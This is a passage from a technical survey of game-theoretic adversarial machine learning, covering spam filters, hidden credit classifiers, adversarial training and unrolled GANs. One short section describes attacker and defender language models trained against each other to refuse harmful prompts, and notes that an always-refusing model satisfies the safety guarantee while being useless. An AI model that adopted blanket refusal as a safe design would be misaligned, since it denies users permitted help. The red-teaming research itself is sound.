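A sender may also have to estimate the provider's probabilities from earlier draws. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) shows that, outside zero-sum games, the mixed commitment that is best when the sender knows the probabilities is often a bad one when the sender has to estimate them.

In the spam example, the provider did best by using the word filter just under one third of the time, at an expected cost of 1.67. At exactly one third, senders are indifferent between rewriting their messages and leaving them alone. Suppose they have seen 100 draws and rewrite if the word filter came up more than a third of the time. By chance this happens in about 48% of samples, and the provider's expected cost rises to about 3.1. The provider would have been better off using the link filter all the time, at a cost of 2. More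 observations don't remove the problem, because when the true frequency is almost exactly one third, the estimate still exceeds one third about half the time.

The provider can avoid this problem by choosing a probability some distance from the point at which the senders would change their response. If it uses the word filter only 20% of the time, a sample of 100 draws almost never misleads the senders, and the expected loss is about 1.80. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that, with a suitable margin, the leader gets close to the full Stackelberg payoff as the number of observations grows. They add that a leader who commits to a single action needs no margin, since every observation shows the same action.

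In a zero-sum game, the follower's limited observation cannot hurt a leader who plays the Stackelberg strategy. The leader has already planned for the follower's most harmful reply, so a follower who misjudges the probabilities in the leader's strategy can do no more harm than that.

### People who have to guess the classifier

Banks often keep their credit-scoring rules secret, and applicants try to work them out. In Germany, a project crowdsourced data to reverse-engineer the scoring algorithm of the credit agency SCHUFA. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, ask what happens when a bank designs its classifier for fully informed applicants but doesn't show it to them.

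In one model, each applicant sees some of a bank's past decisions, trains a classifier on them, and alters their features so that this classifier would accept the applicant. The price of opacity is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to the classifiers they trained, minus its error rate when they respond to the bank's real classifier.

Hiding the classifier can cause many more errors even when people's guesses about it are nearly right. Suppose applicants with a true score of 0 or more deserve a loan, and anyone can raise their score by up to 2. A bank that expects this sets its cutoff at 2. If applicants know the cutoff, everyone who deserves a loan can reach it and nobody else can, so the bank makes no mistakes. If they all believe the cutoff is 1.99, those with true scores between 0 and 1.99 aim for 1.99 and the bank rejects them. With normally distributed scores (mean 0, standard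 deviation 1), the bank wrongly rejects about 48% of all applicants. If they all believe the cutoff is 2.01, only those with true scores between 0 and 0.01 are wrongly rejected, about 0.4% of all applicants, because they think they can't reach it and give up.

Ghalme and colleagues simulated this setting with applicants who learned from different numbers of examples. With very few examples, keeping the classifier secret raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points. With around 100, the increase was still about 30 points, and more examples hardly reduced it. These figures depend heavily on applicants aiming exactly at their estimate of the approval threshold. A cautious applicant who aimed a little higher would usually get the loan.

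The paper also gives a condition under which secrecy must hurt the bank. Everyone whose outcome changes because of secrecy is rejected but would have been accepted with full information. Each of these rejections adds an error if the applicant is qualified and removes one if not. Secrecy can't remove more errors than the bank would make with full information, so if the share of people whose outcome changes is more than twice the full-information error rate, secrecy adds more errors than it removes.

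On 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, keeping the rule secret lowered the robust classifier's accuracy by about 9 points when applicants had seen few decisions and by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096. Applicants who had seen the fewest decisions fared worst, and the bank rejected roughly half of the qualified ones it would have accepted if they had known the rule. Using the site's social network, Ghalme and colleagues describe one user who would have received a loan with her true details. Nearly all of her contacts had been turned down, so she formed a wrong idea of the rule, changed her details and was rejected too.

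These results support openness in lending but apply poorly to spam. In the loan model, qualified applicants have to alter their features to meet a threshold that the bank has raised to keep out cheats. Most legitimate email gets through without editing, so those who fail because they guessed wrong are mainly spammers, and their failures help the provider. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy lowered the error rate.

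The paper attributes the bank's problem to the fact that it can't predict how applicants will respond once it hides the rule. If the bank knew how applicants form their guesses about the rule, it could train against their responses, and the paper proves that it could learn a good classifier this way from enough data.

In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a setting where applicants arrive one after another and the learner keeps updating its classifier. Applicants see only past classifiers and respond to a weighted average of them, in which each classifier has a fixed fraction of the weight of the one that followed it. If this fraction is 0.9, the learner's worst-case number of mistakes can be up to about 10 times what it would be if applicants could see the current classifier. The number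 of mistakes can also grow with the number of different feature lists that people can alter to produce the same list.

Part of the reason is that hiding the classifier also deprives the learner of information. In the standard open model, people who see that no change would get them accepted leave their features alone, so the learner sees their true features. People who don't know the classifier may alter theirs anyway. But these are worst-case results for learners that do not randomize, so they don't show that secrecy usually hurts the learner.

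### A learner unsure of the attacker's costs

The learner's knowledge can be incomplete too. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) considers a learner who predicts numbers and doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants. The learner has a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters of the attacker's goal, and both sides choose simultaneously. The paper identifies conditions under which this game has exactly one equilibrium, and compares the resulting predictor in experiments with the Nash strategy, the minimax strategy and ordinary linear regression. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) later studies the same class of games.

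The example with one message and one weight shows what a prior does. Suppose the price of editing ρ is either 1 or 4, with equal probability. With simultaneous moves, the learner's equilibrium weight is about 0.83, between the Nash weights of 0.77 and 0.91 for the two known prices. If the learner leads and the sender sees the weight, the learner's costs are:

| Learner plans for | Weight | Cost if ρ = 1 | Cost if ρ = 4 | Average |
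|---|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 0.429 | 0.308 | 0.213 | 0.261 |
| ρ = 4 | 0.820 | 0.447 | 0.145 | 0.296 |
| Either, equally likely | 0.561 | 0.323 | 0.173 | 0.248 |

A learner gets the lowest average loss by planning with the prior, but one that can plan for only a single level of editing difficulty does better here by assuming that editing is easy.

If the learner has a prior over senders, a sender who wants to predict the filter in the simultaneous game has to know that prior, which is even harder to find out than a loss function. If the learner moves first, the sender only needs to see the filter's weight.

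### Secrecy or a design for informed attackers

A provider could try to benefit from both robustness and secrecy by designing its filter for a fully informed attacker and then keeping it secret. In a zero-sum game this is safe, because an attacker who knows less about the filter can't do more harm than a fully informed one.

In other games, designing for an informed attacker isn't necessarily cautious. In the invented examples, both the link filter and the Stackelberg weight did worse than the Nash choice against senders who acted without seeing the model. Both designs work by giving the sender less reason to edit, and they lose that effect when the model is kept secret.

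It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each part of the model whether to publish it. A provider could announce that it blocks unfamiliar links, so that senders know rewriting won't help, but keep the word weights secret, since knowing them would mainly help senders choose their edits. The provider should not count on the weights staying secret if senders can open accounts and send themselves test messages. A lender has a stronger reason to publish its rule, because honest applicants need it too.

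## Adversarial training of deep networks as a leader–follower game

Adversarial training is the standard way to make an image classifier withstand altered inputs. An attack alters each training image so as to raise the network's current loss, and the network then learns from the altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

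min over w of the average over all (x, y) of max{ ℓ(w; ẋ, y) : ‖ẋ − x‖ ≤ r }

The weights w now belong to a deep network, which passes an image through many layers of simple calculations and outputs a score for each class. The loss ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The distance ‖ẋ − x‖ is the largest change to any single color value, so a budget of r = 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to about 3% of its range.

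Adversarial training is the worst-case game that Brückner and Scheffer solved for spam filters with a fixed editing budget, but without the penalty on large weights. The learner chooses the network's weights first, the attacker then alters the images, and the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses. With a linear filter, the problem was convex and the order of moves made no difference. A deep network's loss is neither convex in the weights nor concave in the image, so the problem can be nonconvex and the order of moves can matter.

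Mądry and colleagues approximated the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point within the budget and repeatedly moves every color value a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. After each step, it resets any value outside the allowed range to the nearest limit. On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps per image. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

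### Recomputing the attack keeps the network in the lead

Training alternates between attacking the current network and updating its weights. This alternation alone does not determine which game the procedure solves, although it resembles a search for a Nash equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training* notes a strong connection between adversarial training and two players who take turns giving their best response.

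In a toy game with loss (w − δ)², the learner chooses a weight w and the attacker chooses a perturbation δ, both between −1 and 1. The learner tries to match δ while the attacker tries to get as far from w as possible, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. If the learner leads, the attacker will respond with the endpoint farther from w, which makes the loss (1 + |w|)². The learner therefore does best by committing to w = 0, with a loss of 1.

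Suppose the learner starts at w = 0.5. In the first procedure below, it moves all the way to its best response to the latest attack. In the second, it takes a small step down the gradient (0.1 times its size) and the attacker then recomputes the attack:

| Round | Full best response: weight, loss after the new attack | Small step: weight, loss after the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5, 2.25 | 0.5, 2.25 |
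| 1 | −1, 4 | 0.2, 1.44 |
| 2 | 1, 4 | −0.04, 1.08 |

The first procedure alternates between −1 and 1 forever. The second approaches the leader's solution and then fluctuates around it, at a distance that depends on the step size. Adversarial training resembles the second because the learner changes the weights only slightly before the attacker responds again. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) makes this explicit by treating the attack as an external routine that returns an approximate response to whatever weights the learner submits.

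### Why the learner can ignore the attacker's reaction

Each small training step computes the gradient with the attack held fixed. For the spam filter with one weight, this left out the interaction term and led to the Nash weight instead of the Stackelberg weight. In a zero-sum game, holding the attack fixed can be harmless, even when the attack is at the edge of its budget.

Let L(w, δ) be the learner's loss, let m(w) be its maximum over all allowed attacks, and let δ* be the best attack against the current weights w. For any other weights w′, the old attack δ* is still allowed but may no longer be the best, so

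m(w′) ≥ L(w′, δ*), with equality at w′ = w

The difference between the two sides is therefore smallest at w′ = w. If m has a gradient there, the gradient of the difference must be zero, and

∇m(w) = ∇_w L(w, δ*)

The left side is the leader's gradient, which accounts for the attacker's reaction, and the right side is the ordinary gradient on the altered input. Because the two sides are equal, the learner does not need to differentiate through the steps of the attack. In the toy game at w = 0.5, the attack is δ* = −1 and the ordinary gradient is 2(0.5 + 1) = 3, which is also the slope of (1 + w)².

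Danskin's theorem, from 1966, says when m has a gradient. As Cevher, in *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, states it, the set of allowed attacks must be compact, and the loss and its gradient in w must be continuous. The slope of m in a direction v is then

max over all best attacks δ* of vᵀ∇_w L(w, δ*)

If there is only one best attack, this is the slope of the ordinary gradient in every direction.

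Mądry and colleagues concede that deep networks do not meet these conditions exactly. Many networks use ReLU units, which have a kink at zero because they output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem that allows kinks but still requires an optimal attack. In the toy game at w = 0.5, an attacker who starts at δ = 0.8 and climbs the gradient ends at δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.25. The gradient in w is then −1, so the learner raises w and becomes more vulnerable to the attack at δ = −1.

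Mądry and colleagues tested how often PGD gets stuck at inferior local maxima by starting it from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The final losses for each image were close together, without outliers. This suggests that random restarts would rarely improve the attack by much, though a far stronger attack that PGD cannot find may still exist.

### When several attacks are equally good

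The same experiment casts doubt on the other condition, that the best attack is unique. The attacks that PGD found for an image had similar losses but were about as far apart as random points within the budget. Cevher also reports that optimized attacks are typically not unique.

Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that the gradient at any best attack gives the learner a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. The same problem occurs in the toy game, where the attacks −1 and 1 are equally good at w = 0. Training against δ = 1 raises w, and training against δ = −1 lowers it. Either step, however small, increases the worst-case loss.

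No step could have helped there, because w = 0 is the best weight. With two weights, there can be a step that helps when attacks tie, but following the gradient for only one attack can still leave the learner worse off. Suppose two attacks on an image are equally good and their gradients are (2, 1) and (−2, 1). If the learner moves the weights by −0.1 times the first gradient, the loss under the first attack falls by about 0.5, but the loss under the second rises by about 0.3. The attacker then uses the second, so the learner is worse off. Moving by −0.1 times the average of the two gradients, (0, 1), lowers both losses by about 0.1.

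Danskin's Descent Direction, a method by Latorre and colleagues, generalizes this averaging. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that the set of best attacks can be infinite, so the method collects a finite number of attacks and looks for the best weighted average of their gradients.

*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10, its method increased robustness faster than PGD did early in training, in networks with smooth units and no batch normalization (which rescales the values inside a network). In networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, PGD still did better. According to the paper, current theory cannot explain this. One possible reason ties between attacks do little harm is that they are rarely exact. If one attack is slightly better than the rest, its gradient points in a useful direction,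 but only for steps short enough that no other attack becomes better.

### Whether a best network exists

Most earlier game-theoretic work on deep networks assumed simultaneous moves and guaranteed an equilibrium by letting the players choose probability distributions. Developers usually deploy a single network, so Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, made the classifier the leader and asked whether a single best network exists.

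In this game, the network has a fixed width and depth and uses ReLU units, or other units whose output changes at a limited rate. If every weight lies between −E and E for some number E, the loss is continuous in the network's scores, and the attacker can move each input by at most a fixed distance, then a Stackelberg equilibrium exists, and its network solves the min-max problem of adversarial training. The equilibrium exists because the worst-case loss is continuous in the weights, and a continuous function on a closed, bounded set has a lowest value. Without the bound E, the loss could keep falling as the weights grew, as it did for the insurer whose customers aimed at their true values.

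Gao and colleagues also compare the orders of play for a finite set of training inputs. The learner's loss when it leads with a single network is at least as high as its loss in the simultaneous game with randomization, which is at least as high as its loss when the attacker leads. The example with links and attachments has the same ranking, so the order of play can matter for deep networks even when the game is zero-sum.

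Gao and colleagues also give a theorem about adversarial accuracy, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under any attack within the budget. They use the Carlini–Wagner margin loss, the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. They conclude that the equilibrium network for this loss has the highest adversarial accuracy of all networks with the same structure.

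The proof has a gap. It correctly shows that an attack with the highest margin loss causes an error whenever any allowed attack does. It then treats the network with the lowest average margin loss as the one with the fewest errors, which does not follow. Suppose a classifier computes the score ux + v, with u and v between −1 and 1, and calls an input positive if the score is above zero. Two thirds of the inputs are positive and have x = 1, the rest are negative and have x = 0, and the attacker can move x by 0.1:

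| Classifier | Average margin loss under attack | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| u = 1, v = −0.5 | −0.4 | 100% |
| u = 1, v = 1 | −0.9 | 67% |

The second classifier has the lowest possible average loss because its large margins on positive inputs outweigh its errors on negative ones. Adding a hidden layer of ReLU units would not change this. The existence theorem is unaffected, but the claim about accuracy does not hold in general.

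Gao and colleagues also found that many networks can be almost equally robust. They retrained a small CIFAR-10 network on unaltered images while allowing its weights to change by at most 3%. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 72.2% to 75.4%, and adversarial accuracy stayed at about 40.1%.

### Different objectives for the two sides

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, object to the loss that the attacker maximizes. Both sides care about the number of errors, but cross-entropy is a smooth substitute for it, called a surrogate loss (unrelated to the surrogate models of transfer attacks). Because the surrogate is an upper bound on the error, the learner limits errors by lowering it, but the attacker can raise it without causing any.

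In one of the paper's examples, a classifier gives an input (x₁, x₂) the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ for three classes. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker can move the input by a distance of 0.8:

| Attacker's aim | Altered input | Scores | Cross-entropy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0.55 | Right |
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.97 | Right |
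| Highest margin | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The attacker who maximizes the cross-entropy spreads the classifier's probability across all three classes but never changes its decision. This cannot happen with two classes, because the cross-entropy then rises exactly when the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct class's.

Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker choose the wrong class and the allowed change that maximize the margin, which is the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. The attack causes an error if the maximum margin is positive, while a negative maximum means that no allowed attack can cause one. The learner still minimizes the cross-entropy on the altered images. Giving the two players different objectives also avoids the flaw in Gao and colleagues' theorem. The attacker deals with one image at a time, so a larger margin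 is always a better attack. The learner averages over images, and with the cross-entropy it gains almost nothing from extra confidence on images it already classifies correctly.

The game is non-zero-sum only in its training objectives. Unlike a spammer, who wants sales, the attacker still wants as many errors as possible, and its edits carry no penalty. But the attack no longer maximizes the learner's own loss, so the envelope argument fails and the interaction term can be nonzero. The paper's training algorithm still updates the weights with the attack held fixed, so it follows the leader's gradient only approximately.

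The attack, called BETA (Best Targeted Attack), runs a separate search for each wrong class and keeps the most successful result. These are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images classified correctly by a standard network, ResNet-18. "Best" is the version of the network that did best on separate validation images during training, and "last" is the final version. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size:

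| Trained against | Unaltered, best | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 46.74 | 39.90 | 44.36 | 42.62 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 | 45.67 | 45.39 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 | 49.96 | 48.67 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

BETA training's clearest benefit is that it nearly eliminates robust overfitting, the loss of robustness on test images when training continues too long. Robey and colleagues attribute this to the better objective. However, a developer who keeps the best version from training gains little from BETA. The two networks trained with 10 steps are almost equally robust against APGD. BETA also needs far more computation, because with ten classes it runs nine searches per image. The comparison does not separate the effect of the new objective from that of the additional searches.

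When used to test trained networks, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a widely used combination of four attacks, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models, and was about five times as fast. But an existing version of APGD that targets specific wrong classes did as well or slightly better on all nine with the same number of steps. Attacking the cross-entropy instead of the margin does not always weaken the attack much. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 45.8% under the 20-step cross-entropy attack and 46.8% under a 30-step attack on the margin.

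*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the non-zero-sum formulation and calls BETA training's robustness on CIFAR-10 "competitive", which fairly describes these results.

### Attackers and defenders that are both language models

The same choice between zero-sum and separate objectives arises in training language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), the attacker writes a prompt, the defender answers, and a reward model scores the answer for harmlessness and helpfulness. The defender maximizes the score and the attacker minimizes it. The paper proves that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every prompt safely, assuming a bare refusal scores zero.

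If harmful answers score below zero, a developer who moves first can secure the same guarantee, because a model that always refuses never scores below zero. A model can therefore meet the guarantee without being useful.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) argues that the game is inherently non-zero-sum because the two sides' goals are not perfectly opposed. For instance, a nonsensical answer to a harmful request is bad for the developer but also useless to the attacker. The paper's method trains the attacker and defender models jointly, each for its own reward. Because the attacker is a network that learns gradually, its prompts need not be best responses to the defender's current weights. Even if the attacker did respond optimally, the defender would still have to account for an interaction term because their rewards are separate.

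## Training through the attacker's steps

Ordinary adversarial training holds the attack fixed when it updates the weights. In a zero-sum game, this is harmless if the attack is the worst one possible, but real attacks stop after a few steps and may not reach the worst case. If the two sides have separate objectives, the learner needs the interaction term even against a perfect attack. One way to compute this term is unrolling, in which the learner runs K steps of the attack, treats the result as a function of the weights, and differentiates through all K steps.

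### An unfinished attack

Suppose the learner chooses w to lower the loss wδ − δ²/2 and the attacker chooses δ to raise it. The best attack is δ = w, which makes the loss w²/2, so the leader's true gradient is w. An attacker who starts at δ = 0 and climbs the gradient with a step size of ½ repeats

δ ← δ + ½(w − δ)

and covers half of the remaining distance each time. After one step, δ = w/2. The ordinary gradient treats this δ as a constant and equals δ itself, or 0.5w. The full gradient also counts the attacker's reaction. The loss still rises with δ at a rate of 0.5w, and δ grows by 0.5 for each unit of weight, so the interaction term is 0.25w and the full gradient is 0.75w.

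| Attack steps | Ordinary gradient | Interaction term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5w | 0.25w | 0.75w |
| 2 | 0.75w | 0.1875w | 0.9375w |
| 4 | 0.9375w | 0.0586w | 0.9961w |
| Finished | w | 0 | w |

The interaction term corrects for the unfinished part of the attack, and it shrinks as the attack nears completion. Ablin, Peyré and Moreau (2020), in *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum*, prove that this holds generally when the inner problem is smooth and strongly convex. The error of the unrolled gradient is then close to the square of the ordinary gradient's error.

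In the example, unrolling K steps gives exactly the same gradient as running 2K steps and holding the result fixed. Ablin and colleagues estimate that differentiating through the steps takes about as much computation as running them, so a learner could get the same accuracy with similar computation by running the attack for longer. Unrolling also requires keeping the intermediate steps in memory.

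The unrolled gradient is exact for an attacker who always stops after K steps, but only approximate for one who continues until the attack is optimal. Training with it can therefore favor weights that defeat a K-step attack, even if a longer attack would succeed.

### When the two sides want different things

The earlier example with one spam message behaves quite differently. There the learner minimizes ½(wẋ − 1)² + w²/8 and the sender minimizes wẋ + (ẋ − 1)². Suppose the sender starts from the original message, ẋ = 1, and moves down its own gradient with a step size of ¼, which again covers half of the remaining distance each time. These are the learner's gradients at the Nash weight, w = 1:

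| Sender's steps | ẋ | Ordinary gradient | Interaction term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.016 | 0.141 | 0.156 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.001 | 0.220 | 0.221 |
| Finished | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In this game, as the simulated sender approaches its best reply, the interaction term grows and the ordinary gradient approaches zero. A learner that relied on the ordinary gradient would stay at the Nash weight, while following the full gradient would reduce the weight. Simulating more of the sender's steps therefore does not replace unrolling them.

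Ablin and colleagues show that unrolling also loses its special accuracy when the learner's and attacker's objectives differ. Its error then shrinks only in proportion to the attack's error, so the learner needs both the interaction term and an attack run nearly to completion.

### SALT

Zuo, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Regularization as Stackelberg Game*, applied unrolling to language models, with the aim of improving accuracy on ordinary text. Their method is called SALT. Words are discrete, so the attacker changes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. The learner minimizes

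ℓ(w; x, y) + α · D(w; x, δ)

where the first term is the usual loss on the unaltered text. The second is a penalty, with weight α, on how much the model's output probabilities change when the attacker adds δ to the embeddings. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.) The attacker chooses δ to make D as large as possible within a budget.

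For each batch of training text, SALT goes through these steps:

1. It draws a small random δ. The attack cannot start from zero, because D is at its minimum there and has no slope.
2. It moves δ up the gradient of D and, if δ exceeds the budget, pulls it back to the nearest allowed point. It does this K times.
3. It computes the ordinary gradient in the weights, with δ held fixed.
4. It adds the interaction term and updates the weights.

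The fourth step looks expensive, because the derivative of δ with respect to w has an entry for every pair of an embedding value and a weight. But the learner only needs the product of this huge table with one vector v, the slope of D at the finished attack. With a single attack step of size s that stays within the budget, the interaction term is approximately

α · s · [ ∇_w D(w; x, δ₀ + hv) − ∇_w D(w; x, δ₀ − hv) ] / (2h)

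where δ₀ is the random starting point and h is a small number. This takes two extra backward passes through the network. Zuo and colleagues call the overhead insignificant, but an ordinary update with one attack step needs only about two passes for the penalty, so unrolling roughly doubles that part of the work.

### What SALT improved

The main comparison is with SMART, a method that uses the same kind of penalty but leaves out the interaction term. Zuo and colleagues used one attack step for translation and two for the language-understanding tasks of the GLUE benchmark. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one, and higher is better in every row:

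| Test | No attack in training | SMART | SALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Vietnamese, BLEU | 30.3 | 31.5 | 32.8 |
| German–English, BLEU | 34.7 | 35.5 | 36.8 |
| French–English, BLEU | 38.2 | 38.9 | 39.7 |
| English–German, BLEU | 28.4 | 29.1 | 29.6 |
| GLUE development set, average | 81.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 |
| ANLI development set, accuracy | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

SMART was the strongest of the other methods almost everywhere, the exception being English–Vietnamese, where a method called FreeLB scored 31.6. The translation results are the best evidence for SALT, because Zuo and colleagues ran every method themselves. For GLUE, they took SMART's scores from its own paper and reported SALT's best result on each dataset, so differences in tuning could explain part of the 0.7-point gap. On GLUE's separate test set, SALT averaged 82.0 and FreeLB 81.2, but SMART had no comparable score.

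These results don't measure security. ANLI is a set of difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, which people wrote and tested against a language model. The questions predate SALT, and nobody searched for inputs that fool the SALT model in particular, as a follower would.

The paper's explanation for the gains is also doubtful. It argues that ordinary training produces perturbations so strong that the model fits the unaltered text badly, and that a leader avoids this by anticipating the attack. SALT did reach a lower training loss than SMART on the two tasks where the paper plots it.

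In the toy game, however, the interaction term usually has the opposite effect. Suppose the learner also has a loss of ½(w − 1)² on clean data, so it would choose w = 1 without an attack. After one attack step of size ½, the ordinary gradient leads to w = 0.67 and the full gradient to w = 0.57, which fits the clean data worse. The full gradient leads to a better fit on clean data only if the attack overshoots its best point. With a step size of 1.5, for example, the ordinary gradient leads to w = 0.4 and the full gradient again to w = 0.57.

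The attacks in the translation experiments don't seem too strong either. For English–Vietnamese, the starting noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001 in each embedding value, and the attacker then took one step with a learning rate of 0.00001. With Adam, one of the two optimizers that Zuo and colleagues tried, the first step changes each value by at most the learning rate, so the model would have trained mostly against random noise. SALT may well improve translation, but it is unclear why.

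### Whether ordinary training treats the players as equals

In the conventional training algorithm that Zuo and colleagues describe, the attacker computes a new δ against the current weights for every batch, so the learner already leads. This does not support their claim that conventional training gives the two players the same priority because neither knows the other's strategy.

The conventional learner does not estimate how δ would change if the weights changed. It wouldn't need to if the attack ran to completion. The loss on unaltered text does not depend on δ, and the learner minimizes the same penalty that the attacker maximizes, so Danskin's theorem would then apply under the conditions given earlier. The learner is already the leader without SALT, and SALT gives it the correct gradient against an attacker who stops after one or two steps.

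### Differentiating the end point instead of the steps

A learner can also find the interaction term without following the attacker's steps. In the spam example, the sender's best reply satisfies w + 2(ẋ − 1) = 0. If w rises by a small amount, ẋ has to fall by half that amount to keep the equation true, so dẋ/dw = −½. This is called an implicit gradient because it comes from the equation the reply satisfies, not from a formula for the reply. With many features, the learner has to solve a system of linear equations with one unknown per feature, which can take a lot of computation.

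In *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used implicit gradients to make image classifiers robust with less computation. A common shortcut, Fast-AT, attacks each training image with a single step that moves every color value by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss. This attack depends only on the sign of the gradient, which a tiny change in the weights almost never flips, so the attack stays the same and the interaction term is zero.

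Their method, Fast-BAT, moves each color value in proportion to its gradient and then clips it to the allowed range:

δ = clip( z + s · ∇_δ ℓ(w; x + z, y) )

where z is a first rough attack and s is the step size. This δ is the exact solution of a simplified attacker's problem, in which the loss is linear around z and the attacker pays for the squared distance from z. A color value that has reached its limit stays there when the weights change slightly, so only the values strictly inside their limits contribute to the interaction term.

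Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) with each method. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly, with the same editing budget in training and testing:

| Method | Unaltered, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Unaltered, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 82.4 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 12.5 | 7.7 |
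| Fast-AT with gradient alignment | 79.7 | 43.2 | 58.3 | 18.0 | 25.1 |
| Fast-BAT | 80.0 | 45.2 | 68.2 | 18.8 | 20.5 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 81.4 | 47.1 | 61.6 | 23.0 | 121.5 |

Gradient alignment adds a penalty that keeps the network's gradients pointing in similar directions for nearby images. Fast-BAT withstood attacks better than both versions of Fast-AT and better than training with two ordinary PGD steps, which reached 41.7% and 15.4% under AutoAttack. Seven PGD steps without any interaction term produced the most robust network at both budgets, but took about six times as long to train. We would expect this from the toy game, since a longer attack leaves less to correct.

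It is unclear how much of Fast-BAT's advantage comes from the interaction term, because its attack also differs from those of the other methods. The paper tests several weights for the term, but three of the four results are identical to those it lists elsewhere for different attack step sizes. Testing Fast-BAT with the same attack but without the interaction term would have settled the question.

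Zhang and colleagues also argue that the interaction term matters even when the attacker maximizes the learner's own loss, as long as the attacker has a budget. But their equations imply that the term is zero when the attacker reaches an exact maximum. For each color value, the term multiplies how much the value moves when the weights change slightly by the slope of the loss. A value at its limit does not move, and the slope is zero for a value inside its limits, so every product is zero. The term is not zero in Fast-BAT because its attack maximizes a simplified loss instead of the real one.

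The Fast-BAT paper objects that SALT differentiates through the step that pulls δ back into the budget, a step that has kinks. The objection is fair in theory, but in practice the kinks occur only where a step lands exactly on the boundary, and Fast-BAT's formula changes abruptly there too. For a single clipped step, unrolling and the implicit method give essentially the same formula.

### Unrolling in image generators

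Unrolling was already known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, produces images and another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. GANs often suffer from mode collapse, where the generator produces only a few kinds of image. It settles on images that the discriminator classifies as real, then switches to another kind once the discriminator learns to reject them.

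In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016), the generator is the leader. It computes its gradient through K future steps of the discriminator, so its update takes into account that concentrating on one kind of image will soon stop working. The discriminator then takes only one real step. As in the toy game, the interaction term is zero when K = 0 and vanishes again as K grows without limit.

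Metz and colleagues tested this on images made of three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many of them the generator produced, on average, when the discriminator was a quarter or half the generator's size:

| Unrolled steps | Quarter-size discriminator | Half-size discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 628 |
| 1 | 65 | 524 |
| 5 | 236 | 732 |
| 10 | 327 | 817 |

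Five or ten steps helped in both cases, but a single step made the half-size version worse. In a separate test with colored digits, a single step also made the range of colors less realistic. Metz and colleagues suspect that using only one step causes the two networks to oscillate. They deliberately used small networks in the 1,000-combination test, because reasonably large ones produced every combination without unrolling. The computation for each training step grows in proportion to K, the number of unrolled steps.

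In a control on a simpler dataset, the generator trained against the discriminator's future state but did not differentiate through the steps that led to it. Full unrolling worked better, so the benefit on that dataset did not come only from facing a stronger discriminator.

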